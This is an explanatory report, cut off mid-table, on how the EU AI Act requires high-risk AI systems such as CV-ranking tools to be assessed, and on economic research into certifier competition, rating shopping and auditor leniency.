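# Market-based certification and competitive auditing of high-risk AI systems

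## What must a high-risk AI system prove under EU law, and who checks it?

In market-based certification and competitive auditing, private parties are paid to verify that an AI system meets set requirements. A developer may buy a certificate from one of several rival certifiers, a government may license private firms to supervise developers, or a sponsor may pay testers for each failure they find. In the European Union, the requirements come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

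The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. Most AI poses little or no risk and faces light rules or none. High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups and face the heaviest demands. Before selling one, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Most developers may do this themselves, under a procedure called internal control. A minority must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work.

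Suppose a firm sells employers a tool for ranking CVs. The firm is the developer ("provider" in the AI Act), and an employer who uses the tool is a deployer. Job applicants, who neither choose the tool nor pay for it, have the most to lose.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, border control and the courts. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a redline of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the employment entry covers systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the CV-ranking tool falls under Annex III.

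Remote biometric identification systems are also high-risk. They identify people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a reference database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. This category does not include a phone that only checks whether a face is its owner's.

An AI system listed in Annex III is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common layout might qualify for this exemption. A tool that ranks applicants probably would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants' suitability from their personal data is a fairly clear case of profiling. The developer makes the initial judgement alone, but must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the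 reasoning to a national authority on request. The database entry also had to include a short summary of the grounds until July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council removed that requirement.

The second route starts from product-safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices and toys are examples. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four staff members of Germany's national accreditation body, argues that this design takes too little account of risks specific to AI because the category inherits its boundaries from the product laws. Vehicles, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery are listed in a separate part of Annex I. The Act's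 requirements do not apply directly to those products, and lawmakers will write matching requirements into the sectoral rules.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act, which the Commission enforces. Those rules became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Conformity assessment, by contrast, covers the finished system with its intended use. A firm that builds its CV-ranking tool on another company's language model still has to assess the tool. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the model's supplier will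 provide for that assessment.

### What the developer must show

The requirements fill Articles 8 to 15. In brief, a developer must:

- run a risk management process over the system's whole life, covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge compliance;
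- build in automatic logs of the system's operation;
- give deployers the information they need to use the system properly;
- make human oversight possible;
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

A separate article adds a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the firm designs, tests and monitors what it sells.

The CV-ranking tool's documentation must describe what the tool optimises for, where its training data came from and how accurate it is for the particular groups of people it will rank. It must also include dated and signed test reports. Checking for bias may require data on ethnicity or health, which firms are ordinarily not allowed to process. A new Article 4a lets developers use such data when nothing else would work, provided they delete it once they have corrected the bias.

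These requirements set no pass mark. Article 9, in Osborne Clarke's redline, requires the developer to define its own metrics and thresholds, suited to the system's purpose, before the system is tested against them. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article does not specify who decides whether it is. If the developer finds that the tool ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, it has to decide which statistical measure of the gap to use and how large a gap it can defend. Two competent firms could decide differently, and an outside checker would face the same uncertainty.

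Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that turn general legal duties into specific procedures, should narrow that freedom. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the matching requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025, *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*). Developers may devise their own solutions, but cost and legal uncertainty push them towards the standards.

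That gives the committees considerable power. Berendt and colleagues complain that large international companies dominate them, while civil society groups often have only observer status. If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Commission may, under certain conditions, adopt its own "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the developer of the CV-ranking tool checks the tool's compliance itself, without a notified body. This procedure, called internal control, applies to systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment. The developer verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and uses its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.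 It then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, applies the CE marking, registers the tool in the EU database and keeps the declaration available for ten years.

Nobody outside the firm has to read the file before the tool goes on sale. Internal control also produces no certificate that could expire, but the developer must keep its declaration up to date and repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. If the tool keeps learning from employers' choices, the resulting changes do not count as substantial modifications as long as the developer described them in advance in the documentation.

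For biometric systems the answer turns on standards. A developer that has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where those apply, may choose between internal control and a notified body. It loses the choice, and a notified body becomes compulsory, in any of these cases:

- no harmonised standard exists and no common specification is available;
- the developer has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
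- common specifications exist in place of a standard and the developer has not applied them;
- the standard carries a restriction in the Official Journal, in which case the outside assessment covers only the restricted part.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead of a private body. Market surveillance authorities are public agencies that check products already on sale.

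When standards are missing, the maker of a face-recognition system must bring in an outsider, presumably because nobody has settled what compliance looks like. Oddly, the maker of the CV-ranking tool decides that for itself, even though it faces the same gap in the standards.

Regulated products follow the assessment procedure in their own sectoral law, which also covers the AI requirements. Most of these laws draw on a common EU set of eight modules, lettered A to H, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as varying in how far they involve an outside or accredited in-house body. Medical devices have their own procedures. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards throughout. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.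 A system that falls under both Annex III and one of these product laws follows the sectoral procedure.

### What a notified body does

Under the full outside procedure in Annex VII, a notified body examines the developer's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. For the documentation review, the developer must give the body whatever access to its training, validation and test data the work requires. The body may ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. It can get access to the model itself, including its parameters, only after exhausting every other reasonable means and submitting a reasoned request. If the system fails because of its training data, the developer must retrain it before applying again.

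Testing, auditing and certification are separate parts of this procedure. Testing means running the system and recording what it does. A tester of the CV-ranking tool might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the ranks. Auditing means comparing evidence, including test results, with stated criteria. An auditor might check whether the developer set its thresholds before seeing the results and whether the test CVs resemble those of real applicants. Certification records the auditor's conclusion in a document that others rely on without repeating the work. It is hard to determine how much any of the three can establish about an AI system.

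A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and one for an Annex I system at most five. The developer can renew either after a new assessment. The notified body periodically audits the developer's quality management system. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the AI system no longer complies and the developer fails to correct the problem in time.

### Who selects and pays it

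Under Article 43, the developer can choose any of the notified bodies to carry out the assessment, and it pays that body under a contract. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the Act for relying on this arrangement, known as auditee-pays.

Article 31 of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires a notified body to be independent of the developer whose system it assesses, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its role. It must also carry liability insurance, unless its home state takes on the liability.

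Other provisions make it harder for developers to shop around. A developer must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. These rules address ownership, side business and secrecy about failures, but they do less about bodies' dependence on developers as customers. Article 31 does not cap the share of income that a body may draw from one developer, or require developers to change bodies after some number of years. A notified body also needs the developer's agreement to subcontract work.

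In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council made an exception to the usual pattern for one small class of systems. The Commission's AI Office now solely supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body performs badly. The developer still pays the body directly.

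Biometric systems are the main candidates, since systems related to Annex I products are largely outside this arrangement. The AI Office would supervise a CV-ranking tool that a company built on its own model, but the tool would still go through internal control. The class is small, but it shows that EU law can make a developer pay for an audit without letting it choose the auditor.

### The position in December 2026

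Developers do not yet have to put a CV-ranking tool through any of this, because the amending Regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Accounts give different adoption dates for that Regulation because they refer to different stages. Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July, the date the Official Journal uses. It was published on 24 July.

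| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending Regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems, including CV-ranking tools and biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to Annex I systems |
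| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, even those sold before the rules applied |

A high-risk system already lawfully on the market when the rules start to apply to systems of its kind is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one unit sold before that date covers later units of the same type and model. A developer that starts selling its CV-ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore go on selling the unchanged design for years without a conformity assessment. AI products change often, so how long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on which changes authorities treat as significant.

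The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Both matter particularly for biometrics. If no harmonised standard or common specification covers biometric systems in December 2027, every developer of a new one will need an outside assessment. A standard finished by CEN and CENELEC will change this only once its reference is published in the Official Journal.

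An organisation that wants to assess high-risk AI systems as a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its home country. It normally submits an accreditation certificate, in which the country's single national accreditation body confirms its competence. The authority checks the organisation against the requirements of Article 31 and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The organisation may start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it has no accreditation. The German testing company DEKRA has an accreditation for biometric systems, but that alone does not make it a notified body. The definitive list of notified bodies is the Commission's public database, NANDO.

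The amendments try to speed up the supply of assessment bodies. A body that already assesses medical devices, for example, can now seek designation under both the device law and the AI Act with a single application, where the device law provides for one. It may also assess the AI inside those devices before it has its AI Act designation, provided the authorities checked its independence and competence when they designated it under the device law. The recitals describe this interim arrangement as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules for products begin. The operative text, however, only sets January 2028 as the deadline for applying for AI Act designation.

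One change adds to the requirements. Assessments of regulated products must now also cover the developer's quality management system, including the periodic audits, which the earlier wording left out.

A new Annex XIV lists the codes that define what each notified body may assess. The codes cover products, underlying technologies such as generative AI, and three biometric uses: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. There are no codes for recruitment, education or credit scoring, because no law requires a notified body to assess those systems.

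### Is internal control enough?

Berendt and colleagues, writing for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of oversight in fields where a bad decision can deprive someone of a job or a school place. Their first recommendation is compulsory independent audits. They add that private organisations write the standards and private firms then check themselves against them, so public bodies have little part in either step. They also want audits to be repeated, because updates and new settings change how a system behaves. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company of the kind that would gain business from such a rule. That is a reason to read the proposal with care, though the argument about employment and education can be judged on its merits.

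Legislators can defend self-assessment partly on grounds of cost. Even Berendt and colleagues acknowledge that it is meant to reduce administrative burdens, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council justified their amendments by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected". When they revised Article 43, they kept internal control for the CV-ranking tool and the systems listed alongside it.

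The other reason is capacity, as the Act itself shows. Article 43(6) lets the Commission move any of the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III from internal control, the default, to outside assessment without a new law. In doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity and resources.

The capacity argument is strong for now, because requiring a certificate from bodies that do not yet exist would keep products off the market. But it is an argument about timing, and it is partly circular. Testing companies have little reason to hire specialists in recruitment software while no rule creates demand for their audits, and member states currently have no code under which to designate these companies. The cost argument is harder to judge, since neither the amending Regulation nor its critics estimate what an outside audit of a CV-ranking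 tool would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

Evidence on how well internal control works will arrive slowly, because the duty does not begin until December 2027 and developers will then keep the assessments in their own files. The Commission will learn about the quality of these assessments only from complaints, incidents, and market surveillance authorities that ask for the files and test the systems themselves. Some of those authorities are still being set up. Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law in July 2026, and the country plans to concentrate market surveillance of AI in the Federal Network Agency. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the testing companies' association, welcomed the plan and called for the agency to build up its capacity quickly.

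## What can a certificate achieve when buyers cannot judge an AI system themselves?

An employer buying a CV-ranking tool can compare prices, speed and features, but it cannot easily tell whether the tool rejects good applicants or treats similar people differently. The developer usually knows more about this. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed such a market with used cars as the example. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") pay the same price for both. Owners of good cars then hold on to them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons, a problem economists call adverse selection.

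Suppose half the CV-ranking tools on sale are safe and half are unsafe. An employer would pay 100 for a tool it knew to be safe and 40 for one it knew to be unsafe. Since it cannot tell them apart, it offers the average, 70. A safe tool costs its developer 80 to supply, so the developer would lose 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Once employers realise that only unsafe tools remain, they offer 40. An unsafe tool costs 35 to supply, so its developer stays and earns 5 per sale. Safe tools disappear even though each was worth 20 more to an employer than it cost to supply.

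The market can collapse entirely when quality varies continuously. In Akerlof's own example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price p, only owners of cars worth less than p to them will sell, so the average quality on sale is p/2 and buyers will pay at most three-quarters of p. Because this is always less than the price, no cars are sold.

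An honest certifier that charges 10 and passes only safe tools would bring safe developers back. A certified tool sells for 100, which leaves its developer 10 after the fee and the cost of 80. A developer who could build either kind would also choose the safe one, since it earns 10 rather than 5. Safe developers return only if the fee is below 20 and unsafe tools fail. If unsafe tools could also pass, the price of a certified tool would fall back to 70.

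A certificate can also be a waste of money. If four in five tools are safe, uninformed employers offer 88, which is enough to keep safe developers in the market without certificates. Each safe developer would still buy one, because a certified tool sells for 100, which leaves 90 after the fee. Certification then shifts income from unsafe developers to safe ones without bringing any more safe tools to market.

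Grossman and Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that good sellers will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey by Dranove and Jin (2010), describes how this "unravelling" works. The best seller discloses first to get more than the average price. That lowers the average quality of the sellers who haven't disclosed, so the next best discloses, and so on down to the worst. The argument assumes that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality, that quality has one dimension and that buyers treat silence as a bad sign. In real markets, at least one of these assumptions often fails, and disclosure stops partway.

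### Why a monopoly certifier may reveal very little

A certifier with no rivals can profit because buyers are suspicious of sellers who don't disclose their quality. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that in a class of markets such a certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

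In this setting, sellers know the quality of their own products. The certifier publicly commits to a flat fee and a rule for what it will disclose. Buyers draw correct conclusions and pay what they expect the product to be worth. For example, three equally common CV-ranking tools might be worth 40, 70 and 100 to employers. The example ignores development costs, which the developers have already paid. Without a certifier, each tool sells for their average value, 70. Once certificates exist and employers assume the worst about tools without one, an uncertified tool sells for 40.

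| What the certificate reveals | Highest fee that works | Who buys | Certifier's income from the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 60 | The best developer | 60 |
| Exact quality | 30 | The best two | 60 |
| Only that the tool is not the worst | 45 | The best two | 90 |
| Nothing, except that the developer paid | 30 | All three | 90 |

Exact certificates earn the certifier less because developers gain different amounts from them. A fee of 60 drives away the middle developer, and a fee of 30 lets the best one keep 30 of its gain. A vague certificate groups the developers together, so each gains the same amount and the certifier can charge all of it. In the last row the certificate carries no information, yet every developer pays 30 to avoid looking like the worst, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 70 it had before the certifier arrived. *Informative Certification* (Celik and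 Strausz, 2026) analyzes a similar case and concludes that such a certifier extracts value without creating any.

This outcome depends largely on the flat fee. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier free to vary its fee with the result can disclose everything and earn just as much. In the example, it would charge 0, 30 and 60. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, however, reformers wanted credit rating agencies to charge flat fees, because a fee that rises with the grade tempts the agency to inflate grades. A flat-fee rule meant to keep grades honest may therefore also lead certifiers to disclose less.

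In Pollrich and Strausz's model, the information lost through a vague certificate harms nobody, because every product sells anyway. But AI developers decide how much to spend on safety, and a vague certificate gives them little reason to exceed the pass mark. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose their quality and finds that a certifier raises it, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would bring about.

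Competition can drive out vague certificates. If a rival offers exact results at a price of 10, the best developer switches because it now keeps 90 instead of 40. The tools left with the vague certificate are then worse on average, so the middle developer switches too. Lizzeri showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure of what they find. Dranove and Jin, reviewing later work, caution that unless competition is perfect, certifiers may still blur their grades and sellers may shop around for a favourable one.

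Sellers may also be unsure of their own products' quality. A developer may not know how its CV-ranking tool treats applicants from a small minority until someone tests it. Celik and Strausz study sellers who have only a private estimate of the chance that their product is good. In their model, a monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal those estimates fully through their choice of contract, but it restricts new testing even though testing costs it nothing. Confident sellers expect to do well in a revealing test, so if the certifier offers one cheaply to doubtful sellers, confident sellers will want that deal too. To keep them on the expensive contract, the certifier must leave them more profit. In the paper's running example, the certifier runs no informative tests at all. For AI, the lack of new testing seems the more worrying shortage, since a certificate that only reflects what the developer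 already believed won't reveal failures nobody has looked for.

### When quality stays hidden after purchase

Economists distinguish between goods that buyers can judge before purchase (search goods), goods they can judge through use, such as used cars (experience goods), and goods they may never be able to judge (credence goods). Darby and Karni introduced the category of credence goods in 1973. Standard examples are medical treatment and car repairs.

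The CV-ranking tool fits the description well. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but never how those it rejected would have performed, so years of use may not expose a tool that keeps rejecting good candidates. This also weakens the other remedies Akerlof listed, such as guarantees and brand names, because an employer can't claim on a guarantee or switch brands over a failure it never notices.

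Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, build a model of two competing AI providers around this problem. It has three stages:

1. Each provider chooses a low-quality or a high-quality model. The high-quality one makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed investment.
2. A provider that chose high quality decides how much to spend on certification, which is always truthful.
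3. The providers set prices, and users choose between them.

Only a share λ of users understand the certificate, and this share rises with the provider's spending on certification. These users count the full benefit of reliability, v, when they choose. The others ignore it, although they would benefit too. All users notice the delay, which reduces the model's value to each of them by ℓ. On average, users therefore value the better model's advantage at λv − ℓ.

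The paper's profit formulas imply that, before development and certification costs, a provider facing a low-quality rival earns more by moving to high quality only when λv is greater than ℓ + c. Here λ is the share of users who understand certificates, v is the value of reliability to each user, ℓ is the loss from delay and c is the extra running cost per user. Suppose reliability is worth 30 to each user, the loss from delay is 2 and the extra running cost is 6. Society then gains 22 for each user served. If only a fifth of users understand certificates, however, demand reflects only 6 of the 30, which is less than the combined 8 for delay and running costs. The share must exceed about 27% for high quality to raise earnings at all, and it must be well above that for the provider to recover its fixed investment.

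Zhang and colleagues call their main result a quality trap. For a range of fixed costs, the only stable outcome in pure strategies is that both providers sell low-quality models, although society would be better off if one of them sold the reliable model. Below that range, at least one provider profits from developing the reliable model, and above it, the model isn't worth developing even for society.

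The model estimates none of these quantities from data, so it shows that a trap is possible but not that any AI market is in one. It may also underestimate how well employers can use certificates. Users who don't understand certificates draw no conclusion from a missing one, but a large company can hire someone to read them or refuse to buy without one. A small firm that hires twice a year is more like the users in the model. The authors recommend simpler and more comparable certificates because they would help such firms.

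### When the buyer does not bear the errors

So far we have assumed that the buyer wants a safe system and only lacks a way to recognize one. That assumption is doubtful for the CV-ranking tool, because when it wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant bears much of the loss. Economists call a harm to people outside the sale an externality.

In the first example, an unsafe tool was worth 60 less than a safe one. Suppose the employer bears 20 of that loss, through missed hires and some legal risk, and applicants bear the other 40. Suppose also that an honest certificate is free and every employer understands it. Employers will then pay 100 for the safe tool and 80 for the unsafe one. The safe tool costs the developer 80 and the unsafe one 35, so it earns 20 from the safe tool and 45 from the unsafe one, and it builds the unsafe one. Counting the applicants' loss, the unsafe tool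 yields a net benefit of 5, against 20 for the safe one. Fully informing employers doesn't change the outcome, because the applicants, who bear most of the loss, don't choose the tool.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue for using insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence to govern AI, but they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They value an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, and note that this return is the firm's own, so it excludes externalities unless someone adds them. Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that an AI system's buyer, its user and the person it harms are often different people, though their equations leave this out. Including it would widen the gap between what reliability is worth and what providers can charge for it.

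Real employers bear some of the applicants' loss, because discrimination claims are expensive and a reputation for unfair hiring puts off good candidates. How much they bear is an empirical question. In the example, developers switch to the safe tool only once the law or public pressure has moved more than 25 of the applicants' loss of 40 onto the employer or the developer.

### Would the market reward a certified tool?

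Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues are more hopeful in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Digital Trust Council, 2026). Applying Akerlof's argument to AI, they argue that firms that invest in safety can't prove it, so buyers discount everyone's claims and the safer firms can't charge more. They think voluntary openness doesn't solve this, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses helps plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids this disadvantage. They propose independent certification in tiers, covering how a system performs in actual use and whether it benefits people, so that buyers can compare systems and pay more for better ones.

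Part of their case rests on a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The low self-ratings support the claim that investors lack information. The survey is weak evidence that safety improves financial returns, because it measured a small group's beliefs rather than actual returns.

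The best precedent for market-based certification is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law required it, but it became nearly compulsory in practice after large corporate buyers began to insist on it when choosing suppliers. Those buyers were protecting data that they owned or had to answer for, whereas an employer that demanded a fairness certificate for a hiring system would be protecting applicants it is about to turn down. SOC 2 therefore suggests that employers will ask for proof of security and of accuracy in finding good hires, because they bear those losses themselves. It is weaker evidence that they will ask for proof about errors that harm only applicants.

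The tiers are a sensible answer to the comprehension problem in the duopoly model, because a busy buyer can read a level more easily than a technical report, but they don't make the buyer care. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that certification may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough, and that price, convenience, speed or brand still drive many decisions. They propose building certificates into procurement rules, insurance pricing, investors' checks and regulation. This is reasonable, but insurers, regulators or public purchasers must then supply much of the reward that the market was supposed to provide.

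### Voluntary and compulsory certificates

Because the CV-ranking tool falls under internal control, any outside certificate for it would be voluntary. A voluntary certificate lets a safe developer stand out, but buyers who prefer uncertified tools can still buy them unless certification is compulsory. In the externality example, banning uncertified tools works even if no employer cares about applicants. The ban leaves only the safe tool, whose developer earns 10 after paying a fee of 10. The total benefit is also 10, compared with 5 from the unsafe tool.

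But the margin is thin, and a fee above 15 would eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues give a similar test for a minimum quality standard. With two providers and the values used above (30, 2 and 6), requiring high quality from both is worthwhile only if each can develop the better model for less than 11 per user in the market. They favour such standards where the stakes are uniformly high and errors are hard to detect, and warn against them where many uses are harmless. Their third instrument, liability, makes low quality more expensive to supply. It doesn't depend on anyone understanding a certificate, but it requires harm that a court can trace to a provider.

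Mandatory disclosure can have unwanted effects. Dranove and Jin report theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose every finding investigate less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. In other models, sellers improve the qualities they must report and neglect the rest. A developer that has to certify its tool for bias against women might do less to prevent bias against disabled applicants.

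Whether certification is voluntary or compulsory also affects how much detail a certificate can carry. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, contrast two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide gives its exact energy use. Sellers with mediocre results will volunteer for a pass mark but not for a precise score that shows how mediocre they are. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, reach a related result for sellers who don't know their quality beforehand. A profit-seeking certifier prefers to offer a precise certificate at a price that leaves some sellers uncertified. A regulator can sometimes inform the market better by making the certificate coarser, because more sellers then buy it. Asseyer and Weksler point out that Energy Star covers 96% of the American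 dishwasher market, whereas only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, which is much finer than a pass mark.

If the law requires certification, the certificate doesn't have to attract developers, so one for CV-ranking tools could report error rates for each group of applicants. A legal requirement also changes what developers want from a certifier. A safe developer has a reason to pay for a strict examination when employers reward a trustworthy certificate. But if the certificate is only a condition of sale and employers don't care how strict the examination was, the developer saves money by choosing the certifier that will pass the tool with the least trouble.

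## Do certifiers who compete for customers become lenient?

Suppose the law required an outside certificate for CV-ranking tools, and a certifier discovered that one tool ranks older applicants too low. The certifier could refuse the certificate and risk losing the developer as a client. It could also be lenient and pass the tool, hoping that nobody finds out. Leniency pays when

G > p × L

where G is the business the certifier would lose by refusing, p is the chance that someone discovers the unjustified pass, and L is what discovery would cost the certifier. If the developer would take 50 of future fees elsewhere, and discovery would cost 400 in fines and lost clients, leniency pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 50/400, or 12.5%.

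A rival can change all three terms. When there is only one certifier, a developer that fails has to fix its tool and come back, so G is close to zero. A second certifier raises G because the developer can now leave, and a reputation for easy passes may attract other developers. Competition also lowers L by reducing the future profit that a certifier would lose in a scandal. If L falls from 400 to 200, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%. And p may fall, because a regulator looking for suspiciously high pass rates can't easily pick out a lenient certifier if every certifier's rate is high.

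Competition also discourages leniency in some ways. A rival gives employers who distrust a certifier an alternative, which raises L, and competitors have a motive to expose each other, which raises p. We can't tell from theory alone which effects are larger.

### Shopping for a verdict

Letting developers choose their certifier can help unsafe products pass even if every certifier is honest. For example, an unsafe tool might have a 20% chance of passing an honest but imperfect examination. If its developer can try two certifiers and hide a failure, the chance of at least one pass rises to 36%, assuming the two make independent mistakes. With three certifiers, it is 49%.

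Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled this behaviour together with leniency. Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a bond or similar investment is to default, and the issuer, meaning the firm that sells the investment, pays them. The model runs as follows:

1. Each agency announces a fee.
2. It examines the investment, learns something imperfect about its quality and proposes a rating.
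3. The issuer sees the proposed ratings and pays only for those it wants published.
4. Investors decide how much to buy. Some allow for the agencies' conflict of interest, while "trusting" investors take ratings at face value.

Nobody pays for a bad rating, so an agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. It inflates the rating if the fee exceeds the loss it expects from damage to its reputation.

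Competition between rating agencies does clearer damage by letting issuers shop for good ratings than by making each agency more tempted to lie. Over a broad range of assumptions, Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies serve the market worse than one, even though two ratings could carry more information. When they add a second period, in which an agency's reputation depends on what it did in the first, one agency does better throughout. Competition doesn't necessarily increase the temptation to lie, because a monopolist can charge more for a good rating (a second good rating adds less than the first), although it also has more future business to lose. Bolton and colleagues also expect more inflated ratings for large or repeat clients, and in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings.

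Rating shopping happened in practice. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, as saying in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

The AI Act guards against developers taking a rejected system to another certifier by requiring a notified body that refuses a certificate to tell the others. A developer can still sound out several bodies before applying and choose the one that seems most lenient. The rule also doesn't cover voluntary certificates, the only kind currently available for CV-ranking tools.

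### What happened when Chilean inspectors got a rival

The most direct evidence on leniency comes from vehicle inspection in Chile, where private stations test cars for emissions and safety faults. Drivers choose the station and pay for the test. The transport ministry decides how many firms may operate in each town and selects them by public tender. Between 2015 and 2024 it added firms in 13 markets outside Santiago, mostly because the number of cars had grown.

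In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used these entries to measure how established stations react to a new competitor. Pass rates would also rise if local cars were getting newer, so they tracked individual cars by licence plate. Using more than 15 million inspections of older cars, they compared results for the same car at the same station before and after entry, and used 49 markets without entry as a control group. They also adjusted for the car's age and each station's existing trend.

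The chance of passing the whole inspection rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chances of passing the emissions and safety tests each rose by about 5 points. Before entry, 90% of cars had passed the emissions test, so the rise cut emissions failures by about half. The increase began about six months before the new station opened. Firms knew well in advance that a competitor was coming, and Barahona and colleagues think the firms were building a reputation for easy passes.

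Enforcement was already intensive. Ministry agents made unannounced visits to each station about once a week, and the ministry rotated the agents to stop them getting too close to the firms. But the agents could not directly see whether a station was manipulating a test. In ten years the ministry revoked three concessions for issuing certificates without inspecting the vehicle.

Concentrations of airborne fine particles rose by about 20% where a competitor had entered. Traffic accidents did not rise, even though stations also passed more cars on safety. One explanation is that drivers who learn that their brakes are faulty repair them anyway, or drive more carefully, to protect themselves. A developer might behave similarly. If a lenient certifier privately told a developer that its CV-ranking tool crashes and underrates older applicants, the developer would have a commercial reason to fix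 the crashes, but perhaps not the bias.

Some of these results are stronger than others. The rise in pass rates held up under two alternative statistical methods, but it was smaller and less precise when the researchers left out station-specific trends. The pollution estimate comes from only seven markets with entry, and after two years it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Barahona and colleagues also report that most of the increase in leniency comes with the second firm and that further firms add little. But only two of the 13 entries, in Vallenar and Los Andes, turned a monopoly into a market with two firms, so the evidence on exactly how many firms it takes to cause harm is thin.

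### Why both stations cheat when both would rather not

The stations' behaviour is puzzling at first because they charge a capped price and share a fixed number of drivers. If both become lenient, neither gains customers and both risk their concessions. Barahona and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model in which leniency attracts drivers but also creates queues.

Take a town with 100 drivers and two stations that earn 20 per inspection. Suppose the risk of losing the concession costs a lenient station 7 per inspection. If only one station is lenient, 75 drivers go there and 25 prefer the shorter queue at the strict one. Each station then earns:

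| | Rival is strict | Rival is lenient |
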